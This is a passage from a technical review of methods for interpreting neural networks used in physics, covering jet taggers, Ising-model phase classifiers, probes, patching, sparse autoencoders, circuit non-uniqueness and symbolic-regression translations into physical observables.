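T₁ and T₂ can carry information even though their weights are zero. T₁ alone gives an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.83 for T₃, but it adds nothing once T₃ is known.

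Kasieczka and colleagues trained the neuron on a million artificial jets drawn from the same approximate theory, and its weights agreed with the predicted ones. The other weights were also zero when the inputs were log(1/Tᵢ), but slightly different from zero when the inputs were the Tᵢ themselves, even though the neuron could have ranked the jets perfectly well with those weights at zero. This is because training minimises a loss that depends on the probabilities, not just the ranking, and with these inputs the neuron can't reproduce the correct probabilities from Tₙ alone.

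The choice of inputs also affected how much data the neuron needed. After training on a million jets with the plain Tᵢ, and at settings that kept less than 60% of the quark jets, the neuron let through about 10% more gluon jets than the best classifier when it had three inputs and over 30% more when it had five. After 16 million jets, the excess was at most 1%.

The match was only approximate on jets from Pythia, a detailed simulation of particle collisions. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units fell short of a perfect AUC by about 10% less than the neuron did. The neuron also did slightly better with the plain Tᵢ than with their logarithms, which the theory does not predict. Kasieczka and colleagues suggest that effects missing from the approximation may be responsible. The neuron's formula is exact for both kinds of jet, but the proof that it is optimal holds only for the idealised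 ones.

### Two neurons that recognise a magnet's phase

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbours tend to align. Below a critical temperature, most spins point the same way, and above it the two directions balance. On a square grid, the critical temperature is exactly 2/ln(1 + √2), or about 2.269 in the model's units. Physicists also know that the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases, is the absolute value of the average spin.

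Kim and Kim (2018), in *Smallest neural network to learn the Ising criticality*, began by training networks with 50 hidden units to recognise the phase from the individual spins. Many hidden units gave all the spins nearly the same weight, either positive or negative, and others had weights close to zero. Kim and Kim therefore built a network with only two hidden units, both of which depend on the average spin y:

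h₁ = σ(y − μ)

h₂ = σ(−y − μ)

logit = 4Λ(h₁ + h₂) − 2Λ

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), the function that turns a logit into a probability. Reversing every spin swaps h₁ and h₂, so the output stays the same, as it should. Kim and Kim set the weights equal in advance and training determined only μ and Λ, so this network is not evidence that training discovers the order parameter. That evidence comes from the weights of the larger networks.

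The predicted phase changes where the logit is zero, at h₁ + h₂ = 1/2. When y is zero, both units equal 1/(1 + e^μ), so the change occurs at y = 0 if μ = ln 3. This is the correct value for an infinite grid, whose average spin falls to zero at the critical temperature. In a finite grid of side length L, the size of the average spin at this temperature shrinks in proportion to L^(−1/8). Kim and Kim derived that μ − ln 3 should then shrink as L^(−1/4) and Λ should grow as L^(1/4). The trained values came closer to these trends as the grids became larger, so the network had essentially learned the exponent 1/8 from the data.

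The two-unit network located the critical temperature about as accurately as an earlier network with 100 hidden units, even on a triangular grid that it had not been trained on:

| Grid | Two hidden units | 100 hidden units | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 2.267 ± 0.001 | 2.266 ± 0.002 | 2.269 |
| Triangular | 3.637 | 3.65 ± 0.01 | 3.641 |

According to the formula, this works because the exponent is the same on both grids and the network needs no other details of the grid it was trained on. A cubic grid has a different exponent, about 0.518. With the exponent for flat grids, the network estimated the critical temperature at 4.470. After Kim and Kim inserted the correct exponent, the estimate was 4.512, which agrees very well with earlier simulations. *Explaining the Machine Learning Solution of the Ising Model* (2024) simplifies the network further and finds close estimates for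 flat grids without any hidden layer.

The two-unit formula does not explain every network that classifies the phases well. Kim and Kim varied the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. Each of their 50-unit networks classified about 95% of test cases correctly. But when the penalty was weak, the pattern of equal weights disappeared, and the critical temperature estimates for the square and triangular grids no longer agreed.

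## Do the parts found inside a network identify its algorithm?

Nobody can write out the decision function of a network with a million weights and make sense of it. Researchers instead look inside such a network for parts with a recognisable job. They hope to assemble these into a circuit, a subset of the network's parts and connections that carries out a given behaviour. The exclusive-or network with two hidden units is a good place to try out their tools, because its formula is known:

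h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ − 2h₂

The predicted class is 1 if f exceeds 1/2.

### Probes

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activations, the values its units take for a given input. For example, h₁ − h₂ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and 0 if neither is, so a linear probe can read "at least one" perfectly from the hidden layer, although neither unit has that value for every pair of inputs.

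No probe can read x₁ from this layer, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the same activations. If we add a third unit, h₃ = ReLU(x₁), with an output weight of zero, a probe can read x₁ without error, yet the network still computes the same function. A successful probe therefore shows that a quantity is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. The quantity may also be present when a linear probe fails, because the network may encode it in a form that no weighted sum can extract.

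### Ablation and patching

Ablation means switching off a part of a network, usually by setting its output to zero, to see what changes. Without h₁, the network never predicts class 1. Without h₂, it gets only (1, 1) wrong, because f rises from 0 to 2. Without h₃, the network's output stays the same. Unlike the probe, ablation distinguishes the units that affect the output from h₃, which only carries information.

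Ablation has the same weaknesses as removing input features. It misses parts that can replace each other, and it can put a network into a state that no input produces. With h₁ switched off, the input (1, 1) gives the activations (0, 1), but in the intact network h₂ is never on while h₁ is off.

Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input instead of with zero. The researcher runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one, then copies the activation of one part from the clean run into the corrupted run. The recovery score measures how far this restores the clean output:

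recovery = (patched output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

A score of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it restored the clean output completely. Take (1, 0) as the clean input, with an output of 1:

| Corrupted input | Output after patching h₁ | Recovery | Output after patching h₂ | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |

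With the first corrupted input, h₁ appears to account for the whole difference. With the second, h₂ recovers twice the difference and h₁ seems to move the output away from the right answer. Both rows are correct, but they concern different comparisons. Going from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes only h₁, while going from (1, 1) to (1, 0) changes both units. Patching just one of them in the second case creates a combination of values that the intact network never produces. A negative score may therefore mean only that a part's clean value does not fit the rest of the corrupted run.

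Ablation and patching are interventions, so they can establish that the output depends on a part of the network under the conditions tested, but not what that part computes.

### Sparse autoencoders

Units may be the wrong parts to look at. The Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, describes the hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions in the space of activations rather than as single units. If so, a network can store more concepts than it has units, an arrangement called superposition. Suppose that two units store three quantities along these directions:

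(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2)

When only the first quantity is active, with a strength of 1, the units have the values (1, 0). Measuring how far this point lies along each direction gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and a ReLU turns these into the correct 1, 0 and 0. If the first two quantities are both active with a strength of 1, the same calculation gives 1/2, 1/2 and 0, which is half the true strength of each active quantity. The arrangement works only if the quantities are rarely active at the same time.

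A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to find such directions. It turns the activations a into a longer list of features z, and then tries to rebuild the activations from them:

z = ReLU(Wa + b)

â = Vz + c

Training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, so it rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises active features. A larger λ leaves fewer features active and usually makes the reconstruction worse. A person or another program then labels each feature from the inputs that activate it. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features this way from a single-layer version of the transformer, the kind of network behind language models.

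Sparse autoencoders produce features that look interpretable even when the transformer is untrained and has random weights, so readable features do not prove that a network learned anything. These features possibly appear because the input data already combine many sparse patterns, which random weights largely preserve. Some features of trained transformers clearly come from learned computation, but the usual average scores often do not separate them from the rest. A scientist who finds a feature for a binding site in a DNA network should therefore check whether an untrained copy of the network has one too.

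Even a feature learned in training may not affect the output, and only ablation or patching can show whether it does. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for finding and controlling concepts in language models.

### Do single neurons have one job?

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the untangling is mostly unnecessary. His best-known example is a neuron in an early image network that responds to both cat faces and car fronts, which researchers had taken as evidence of superposition. He now thinks it detects V-shapes. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, quoted in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) have one main job and about 7% have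 two related ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that this definition of a single meaning is too loose and that several of the examples still look mixed to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that descriptions of single neurons can guarantee a complete picture, because neurons act in combination, the Hindustan Times reports.

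The older figures are inconclusive. In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, and he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. But thezvi warns against directly comparing the 1.7% figure with the later figure of 90%. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026), claims that neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. According to a summary by testingthewaters in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the paper found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of language model raises its loss by only 2.9%.

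How reliable is a label such as "V-shape"? Most labelling methods compare a neuron's activations with a list of candidate concepts on a set of test images and choose the concept that matches best. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far the match on these images can differ from the match on all images of the same kind. If the match is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree, then with probability 1 − δ the error for every candidate is at most

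r = √[ln(2K/δ) / 2n]

where K is the number of concepts and n the number of images. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023. The chosen concept's true match is then at most 2r, or 0.046, below that of the best concept on the list.

The guarantee covers the measured similarity, but a high similarity may not mean that the neuron detects the concept. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept occurs in 0.1% of images and the neuron is active in 5%. The two agree on 95% of the images, mainly because most images neither contain the concept nor activate the neuron. Yet 98% of the images that activate the neuron do not contain the concept. Measures that ignore images with neither the concept nor activation avoid this problem but need more images for a reliable estimate.

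Yan and colleagues also repeat the labelling on random resamples of the images and report a set of plausible labels instead of one. They derive a lower limit for the probability that this set contains the right concept, provided the concept is on the list of candidates and matches better than the others by some margin. The proof treats the resamples as independent trials, but they all come from the same images, so any peculiarity of those images affects them all. A neuron that responds to hospital markings will get the wrong label if "hospital marking" is not on the list.

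### How many circuits fit?

Even if every label is right, the parts might fit together in more than one way. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output, and it computes exclusive-or perfectly.

They first searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of units and connections and running what was left as a network of its own. A circuit passed if it gave the right class for every test input. Next, they tried to read each unit of a passing circuit as a logic gate. A reading passed if each unit's activations for its gate's 0 and 1 fell into separate ranges and the gates together reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

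In the two-unit network, for example, h₁ has the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A threshold between 0 and 1 makes h₁ an OR gate, and a threshold between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Reading h₁ as AND fails because h₂ is also an AND gate, and two copies of AND cannot distinguish (0, 0) from (1, 0). Reading h₁ as OR gives "OR, but not AND", which correctly describes exclusive-or.

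Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction. They started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. The test is a form of patching. It replaces an intermediate result in the algorithm with its value for another input, does the same with the corresponding activations in the network, and compares the two outputs. A placement passed if the outputs agreed after every such swap. For the single exclusive-or network, the searches gave these totals:

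| What they searched for | Criterion | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | Right class on all test inputs | 85 |
| Logic-gate readings of those circuits | Consistent with every unit's activations | 45,543, or 535.8 per circuit |
| Placements of two candidate algorithms | Same output after every swap | 159 |

Both candidate algorithms passed, each in several places. Preferring the simplest explanation did not leave a single winner.

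Some of this variety may reflect real redundancy in the network. If two parts of a network can each perform the computation, both circuits will pass the tests and both descriptions will be true. Méloux and colleagues count them as incompatible because they place the computation in different parts of the network. Different interpretations of a single circuit are harder to reconcile because they attribute different logical steps to the same units.

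The problem grew with network size. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five and trained networks on various logic gates, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which nothing passed. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

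Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It was too big for a full search, so they examined only its last layers, which had three units each, and found 3,209 circuits that passed. Each can be combined with the complete earlier layers, so the whole network has at least as many. This doesn't prove that the same happens in networks with millions of units, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

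### Testing circuits on other inputs

Circuits that agree on four inputs can be compared on other inputs, but this may not show which is best. In an even smaller exclusive-or network, with two hidden layers of two units, several circuits are right on all four inputs, and some have the same number of connections arranged differently. With a little noise on the inputs, they all begin to disagree with the full network. One of the two leading circuits agrees with the full network's class more often, but the other follows its logit more closely for at least one of the inputs. Stretching the inputs, for example from (0, 1) to (0, 10), does not show which circuit is best either.

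Results also depend on how the full network was trained. The network above learned from noisy inputs, which covered much of the area around the four points. If it learns from almost noiseless inputs, the training data do not determine its behaviour elsewhere, and the leading circuits extrapolate in very different ways. One circuit then performs better on noisy inputs and another on stretched inputs. Under some kinds of noise, a circuit can classify more accurately than the full network, but this does not make it a better explanation of that network.

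Interventions can sometimes decide where inputs cannot. There are two simple accounts of the two-unit network:

- It computes OR and AND, and predicts class 1 if OR is true and AND is false.
- It counts the ones and subtracts 2 if both inputs are 1.

Both accounts predict the right class after every possible swap of h₁ or h₂ between the four inputs. But when h₁ comes from (1, 1) and h₂ from (1, 0), the network outputs 2. The second account predicts this number, while the first predicts only that the class is 1. The swaps therefore favour the second account only if the test compares logits rather than classes.

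Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view that a network can have several acceptable explanations, as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and shows how to change it. They compare the situation to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but give identical predictions. They also cite a dispute about patching. Makelov and colleagues warned that a patch can activate normally dormant pathways, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation still predicts and controls the output.

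This reply is convincing if the accounts agree about every intervention anyone intends to make. An engineer who only needs to know which class the two-unit network will predict can use either account, but a scientist who wants to know whether the network counts or applies logical rules needs a stricter test. Méloux and colleagues discuss a suggestion to require a causal justification for everything an explanation leaves out, as well as for what it includes.

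### Networks with a built-in algorithm

Researchers can also test circuit-finding methods on networks whose algorithm they chose. Tracr is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so that each step of the program has a known location. The weights it produces do not resemble those of trained networks, so InterpBench instead trains transformers to follow a prescribed circuit. The training procedure swaps activations between inputs and penalises the network when its output differs from the prescribed algorithm's output after the same swap. It also penalises the network if parts outside the circuit affect the output.

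With such networks, a researcher can count how many of the planted parts a method finds and how many other parts it reports. This is a good test for methods that search for locations, but it is less conclusive for claims about the algorithm, because the planted algorithm may not be the only valid description. For example, the two-unit network was built to count, but "OR, but not AND" also passes every swap if only the class has to match. A method that returned this description would be correct by that criterion, even though the description differs from the planted algorithm.

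### A circuit in a jet tagger

Nobody knows a real scientific classifier's algorithm beforehand. Rai and Ganguly (2026), in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied probes, ablation and patching to a transformer with about 1.3 million parameters. The transformer distinguishes jets that started with a top quark from those that started with a light quark or a gluon, with an AUC of 0.979. A top quark decays into a bottom quark and a W boson, and in these data the W boson decays into two more quarks, so a top jet can have three dense cores, or prongs.

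The tagger has 16 attention heads in four layers. Each head lets every particle collect information from the others and gives some particles more weight than others. Rai and Ganguly switched off one head at a time and selected the six whose removal lowered the scores of top jets most. With the other ten switched off, these six reached an AUC of 0.953, or 97.3% of the full network's. That percentage overstates how well the six heads perform, because random guessing would already give 51%. The probability of ranking a top jet below a non-top jet more than doubles, from 2.1% to 4.7%.

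The six heads are not a unique solution either, as Rai and Ganguly acknowledge. They compared the circuit with 200 random sets of six heads, and eight of those did at least as well, which places the circuit at the 96th percentile. There are 8,008 possible sets of six, so if the sample is representative, roughly 320 would do at least as well. Rai and Ganguly also acknowledge that they did not test whether the circuit is minimal.

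They also switched off heads in pairs. The table shows the fall in the average logit difference, the network's score for "top", for pairs in the same layer. L0H1 stands for head 1 in layer 0, and the values for single heads follow from the sums in the paper:

| Pair | First head off | Second head off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0H1, L0H2 | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| L1H3, L1H0 | 1.50 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
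| L1H3, L1H1 | 1.50 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| L1H0, L1H1 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Rai and Ganguly conclude that these heads are redundant, because removing both does less damage than the two separate removals combined. But if either head could replace the other, removing both should do more damage than the separate removals combined, because removing only one would do little. In all four pairs, removing both heads has the same effect as removing only the second. This would happen if the program accidentally switched the first head back on when it switched off the second. If the program has this bug and the same code switched off the ten heads outside the circuit, the 97.3% is unreliable too.

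The patching results also need care because small changes in the logit difference produce large recovery scores. Rai and Ganguly corrupted each jet by replacing its particles with those of another jet. The average logit difference was 0.021 for the clean jets and 0.089 for the corrupted ones, so the recovery formula divides by −0.068. L0H1's recovery score of 4.25 therefore reflects a change of only about −0.29 in the average, while top jets and the others are about 6 apart at the layer where the network separates them. Rai and Ganguly infer from the score that L0H1 supplies most of the information that distinguishes the jets. The ablation of single heads is better evidence that L0H1 matters, because removing it did slightly more damage than removing any other head.

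Four of the six heads had negative recovery scores. Rai and Ganguly call three of them relays, which need the signal from L0H1 to work properly. All six scores kept their signs when whole jets were swapped instead of their particles. That makes the signs less likely to be an artifact of one kind of corruption. But a negative score alone does not prove that a part is a relay, as h₁ in the two-unit network shows.

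### What the probes add

The claims about physics rest mostly on correlation. Rai and Ganguly trained linear probes to read quantities that physicists use to detect prongs from the tagger's activations. The table gives the probes' R² before the first attention layer and at its highest point:

| Quantity | Prongs it is designed for | Before attention | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₂ | 2 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
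| D₂ | 2 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| N₃ | 3 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| C₃ | 3 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

The two-prong quantities are easier to read, so Rai and Ganguly suggest that the network mainly detects the two quarks from the W boson rather than the full three-prong decay. However, the two-prong quantities already led by about 0.3 before any attention head had acted, and that lead then shrank to about half. Much of the lead may therefore come from how the input describes the particles. Testing an untrained copy of the tagger would show how much.

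In four of the six heads, however, the extra attention to relevant pairs in top jets was greater for three-prong structure than for two-prong structure. Rai and Ganguly reconcile the two findings by proposing that the heads use three-prong structure to set their attention weights but pass on mainly two-prong information. They also describe all three relay heads as attending to heavy pairs of particles, such as the products of a W boson. But attention in one of these heads, L1H1, had a weak negative correlation with the pairs that contribute most to two-prong structure.

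Rai and Ganguly do base one claim about the inputs on intervention. They set four properties of the particle pairs to zero, one at a time. Zeroing the pair's relative transverse momentum had the largest effect, raising the average logit difference by 4.44. They interpret this increase as a loss of performance but an increase of 2.69 for another property as a gain, so only the sizes of the changes are informative. Setting a property to zero may also give the network pairs unlike any in its training data.

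The tagger also contains information before its final readout can use it. After the fourth attention layer, a new probe trained to recognise top jets reached an AUC of 0.977. When Rai and Ganguly applied the network's own final readout to the same activations, the AUC was 0.111, which means the readout ranked most pairs of jets in the wrong order. The next layer converts the information into a form that the readout can use.

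No experiment of this kind connects the two-prong quantities to the tagger's decisions. A physicist could test for a connection by removing only the direction that encodes D₂ from the activations and measuring how much the AUC falls. She would also have to remove other directions of the same size for comparison, because any such removal might make the tagger perform worse.

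## Can a network be translated into quantities scientists already use?

Physicists designed quantities such as C₂ and D₂ by hand to recognise jets. If a handful of such quantities leads to the same decisions as a network, a physicist can study them instead of the network's activations. Wetzel and colleagues describe interpretation as translating what a machine has learned into concepts that people understand. They also distinguish verifying from discovering. A physicist who suspects that a tagger relies on D₂ can train a probe to look for it, but finding a quantity that nobody suspected requires some kind of search.

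### Comparing decisions pair by pair

Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021), in *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, propose such a search. They start with a trained network and a long list of observables, which are quantities that one can calculate from a jet. To compare the network f with an observable g, they take a signal jet x and a background jet x′ and check whether f and g rank the same jet higher. This is the decision ordering (DO):

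DO(x, x′) = 1 if [f(x) − f(x′)] × [g(x) − g(x′)] ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

The average decision ordering (ADO) averages DO over all pairs of a signal jet and a background jet. It is 1 if f and g order every pair alike and 1/2 if their orderings are unrelated. If it falls below 1/2, Faucett and colleagues reverse the observable. The AUC averages over the same pairs but compares a classifier's ordering with the true classes instead of with another classifier's ordering. Neither changes if one takes the logarithm of an observable.

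The search has four steps:

1. Calculate every observable's agreement with the network over all pairs, and keep the best one.
2. Collect the pairs that this observable and the network order differently.
3. Find the observable that agrees best with the network on these pairs alone, and add it to the collection.
4. Train a small network on the observables collected so far, using the true classes. Collect the pairs that it and the original network order differently, and return to step 3.

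Four invented jets are enough to follow the steps by hand. Jets 1 and 2 are signal, jets 3 and 4 are background, and there are two candidate observables, a and b:

| Jet | Network's score | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (signal) | 0.9 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| 2 (signal) | 0.6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The next table gives the jet that ranks higher in each pair:

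| Pair | Network | a | b | a + b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Agreement with network | – | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| AUC | 3/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The search selects a first because a orders three of the four pairs as the network does. b matches the network on the remaining pair, jets 2 and 4, so the search adds b. The sum a + b then orders all four pairs as the network does, including jets 2 and 3, which the network gets wrong. A search for the most accurate observable would have started with b, which orders as many pairs correctly as the network does, though not the same ones.

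The search adds one observable at a time, so it can miss a pair that is informative only in combination. Faucett and colleagues accept this because they want each observable to be meaningful on its own.

### Closing a gap with one observable

Faucett and colleagues applied the search to simulated jets from W bosons, which usually have two cores, and to background jets from single quarks or gluons. Their convolutional network (CNN) received each jet as an image of 32 × 32 cells from the calorimeter, the part of the detector that measures energy, and reached an AUC of 0.9531. A second network reached 0.9504 using six standard observables: the jet's mass, two versions each of C₂ and D₂, and another measure of two-core structure. The difference is small but about nine times its uncertainty.

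The candidates for a seventh observable were 7,545 energy flow polynomials. Each is a sum over groups of cells, in which every term multiplies the cells' shares of the jet's momentum, z, by angular distances between them, θ. One of the simplest is

Σₐ Σ_b zₐ z_b θₐb

If a jet's momentum is split equally between two cells at a distance of 0.4, this sum is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If one cell has 90% of the momentum, the sum is only 0.072, and if one cell has all of it, the sum is 0. Komiske, Metodiev and Thaler (2017), in *Energy flow polynomials*, show that weighted sums of such polynomials can represent every observable that is infrared- and collinear-safe. A safe observable stays the same when the jet gains a particle with almost no energy, or when one particle splits into two parallel ones. Faucett and colleagues also included unsafe versions, such as those that square the momentum shares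 or leave them out.

The search chose one of the unsafe versions:

Σₐ Σ_b Σ_c Σ_d zₐ² z_b² z_c² z_d² √(θₐb θ_bc θₐc θₐd)

A term is zero unless a, b and c are three different cells, so the sum responds to structure beyond two cores. Squaring the momentum shares gives the most energetic particles more weight. In a separate run, the search started from only the jet's mass and its momentum across the beam, and added seven polynomials:

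| Classifier | AUC | Agreement with the CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Jet mass alone | 0.898 | 0.807 |
| Six standard observables | 0.9504 | 0.971 |
| The same six and one polynomial | 0.9528 | 0.971 |
| Mass, momentum and seven polynomials | 0.9528 | 0.974 |
| Mass, momentum and 486 polynomials | 0.9535 | 0.978 |
| CNN | 0.9531 | 1 |

Guidance from the network clearly helped. When Faucett and colleagues used the true classes instead, choosing polynomials by their accuracy on wrongly ordered pairs, the AUC never rose above 0.951. Even the best possible classifier orders some pairs wrongly, and a search guided by the true classes keeps returning to those pairs. Testing every candidate in combination with the polynomials already chosen required six polynomials instead of seven, but this search had not completed its first round when the guided search finished, even with a shorter list of candidates.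 *Learning to Identify Semi-Visible Jets* (2022) later used the same guided search with a different kind of network.

The seventh observable closed the gap in accuracy without bringing the decisions any closer to the CNN's. The six standard observables and the CNN disagree on 2.9% of pairs, and exactly one of them is right on each of those pairs. The difference in AUC implies that the CNN is right on about 55% of them. Adding the seventh observable, a polynomial, leaves about as many disagreements, but each side is then right about half of the time. Two classifiers with AUCs of about 0.95 must agree on at least 90% of pairs, so an agreement of 0.971 is less impressive than it looks.

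The search also did not single out one observable. On the pairs that the CNN and the six observables ordered differently, the chosen polynomial matched the CNN's ordering 62.07% of the time. The number of particles in the jet, measured here as the number of cells with energy in them, matched it 62.05% of the time and also closed nearly the whole gap, with an AUC of 0.9525. Even the polynomial ranked 3,519th reached 0.9524. Faucett and colleagues suggest that describing either the W jets or the background more precisely can improve the classifier. That is a useful finding about jets, but it doesn't show which of the two the CNN does.

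There is also reason to doubt that the CNN computes any of the top candidates. Faucett and colleagues note that CNNs are formally infrared- and collinear-safe, but the best safe polynomial raised the AUC only to 0.9507. They explain that a safe translation would need sums over very large groups of cells, possibly with as many cells in a group as there are pixels. The short unsafe formula would then be a convenient substitute for a long, different calculation.

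### From 64 numbers to a formula

A translation can also start from a network's internal activations. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (Vent, Winterhalder and Plehn, 2026) studies ParticleNet-Lite, which summarises each jet in 64 numbers before classifying it as started by a quark or a gluon. The network's AUC was 0.902 on jets simulated with Pythia.

Vent and colleagues first used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the 64 numbers vary most. They then looked for known observables that correlate with these directions, and trained new classifiers on the components or on the observables:

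| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| All 64 numbers (ParticleNet-Lite) | 0.902 |
| First five components | 0.901 |
| First three components | 0.891 |
| First component | 0.879 |
| Seven observables | 0.884 |
| Seven observables, mostly without rescaling | 0.874 |
| Formula with five of these observables | 0.874 |
| Three observables that stand for the first three components | 0.865 |
| Number of particles | 0.841 |

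Reducing 64 numbers to five barely lowers classification performance, but replacing components with observables lowers it much more. The first component mostly tracks the number of particles. The paper's figures imply a correlation of about 0.95, yet the AUC falls from 0.879 to 0.841 when the number of particles replaces the component. The small part of the component that does not track the number of particles must therefore help considerably with the classification.

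The second component correlates with how widely the momentum spreads around the jet's axis (about 0.84), and the third with how the particles share that momentum (about 0.68). Vent and colleagues tried various combinations of observables for the third component and kept those that correlated well, so the match is partly a product of their search. They found no single observable for the fourth component. The fifth is related to the share of energy that charged particles carry. It varies less than the third but is more useful, since adding it to the first two raises the AUC to 0.896, while adding the third raises it only to 0.891.

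Energy flow polynomials were less helpful. The standard observables matched the components better than any single polynomial did, and the polynomials contain no information about particle types or charges. Vent and colleagues also point out that the physical meaning of an individual polynomial is often unclear, so a description in terms of polynomials may itself need further interpretation.

### Shapley values for correlated observables

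Vent and colleagues then calculated Shapley values for a classifier with four observables, including the number of particles and the jet's width. Quark jets are typically narrow, but the Shapley values for a low width favoured "gluon". They attribute this to the calculation, which uses marginal removal and so ignores the correlation between width and number of particles.

The calculation may have described the classifier correctly. According to the paper, the classifier had learned that a narrow jet with many particles is probably a gluon jet. So for a given number of particles, a smaller width can lower the quark score, and marginal removal is designed to measure such effects. Reading the result as a claim about narrow jets in general would be a mistake.

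When Vent and colleagues replaced the width with an observable that hardly depends on the number of particles, the Shapley values of three of the four observables matched what physicists expect, and the AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.872. They still consider the values of the fourth misleading. That observable measures how much a few particles dominate the jet's momentum, so it is also strongly correlated with the number of particles. The new explanation is more plausible, but it describes a different classifier with different inputs, so it does not show that the first explanation was unfaithful.

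### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Vent and colleagues used PySR, a program that starts with a population of random formulas, changes and recombines them, and favours those that are accurate and short. PySR measures length by counting the variables, constants and operations, so 3x + a has a length of five.

For the number of particles n alone, it found 17.7/n as one of its shortest formulas for the quark score. Longer formulas, such as tanh(850.9/n²), have exactly the same AUC of 0.839 because they rank the jets in the same order, but their scores are closer to the true probabilities. With all seven observables available, the search produced this formula of length 26:

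score = 0.061 + 0.89 × tanh³[0.008C² / (P²(C − 0.29)²) − 0.008Sr + 0.56/N]

N is the number of particles divided by 100, and S measures the variety of particle types. C grows when the momentum is spread over many separate particles, P grows when a few particles carry most of it, and r compares two measures of the jet's width. The function tanh flattens at −1 and 1. The last term gives a jet with few particles a high quark score, as physicists would expect.

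The formula imitates a separate network that Vent and colleagues trained on the seven observables, and both have an AUC of 0.874. The formula therefore explains this substitute rather than ParticleNet-Lite, whose AUC is 0.028 higher.

Five runs of the search gave five different formulas, all with an AUC of 0.874. As printed, the first term of the formula above grows without limit as C approaches 0.29, so a jet with that value gets the maximum quark score however many particles it has. The formula from the fifth run instead jumps at C = 0.41, so interpreting a single term physically would be unwise. Vent and colleagues show that the formulas give nearly the same distribution of scores, but two formulas can do so while ranking individual jets differently. Decision ordering could determine whether these formulas rank jets the same way.

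They also tested the translation on jets from Herwig, a simulation program that models particle formation differently. The AUC fell to 0.801 for the formula, 0.796 for the network with seven observables and 0.804 for ParticleNet-Lite. ParticleNet-Lite's lead over the network with seven observables shrank from 0.028 to 0.008. Much of what the observables miss may be specific to Pythia, in which case a physicist would lose little by leaving it out, but an explanation of the network would still have to include it.

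The five leading directions from Pythia together retain the information on Herwig jets, but their individual roles change. Vent and colleagues call the directions relatively universal because these five still give an AUC of 0.829 on Herwig jets. However, the AUC of the first direction alone falls from 0.879 on Pythia jets to 0.641 on Herwig jets, where the second alone gives 0.801.

### When a unit matches a known quantity

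Correlations can be much higher than these. In *Detecting highly collimated photon-jets from Higgs boson exotic decays with deep learning*, Ai, Feng and colleagues (2024) trained networks to recognise photon-jets, groups of photons so close together that a detector can mistake them for a single photon. One type of network turns each calorimeter cell into 128 numbers, adds up each number over all the cells, and classifies the event from the 128 sums. Some of the sums had a correlation of 0.998 with the depth-weighted total energy in the calorimeter.

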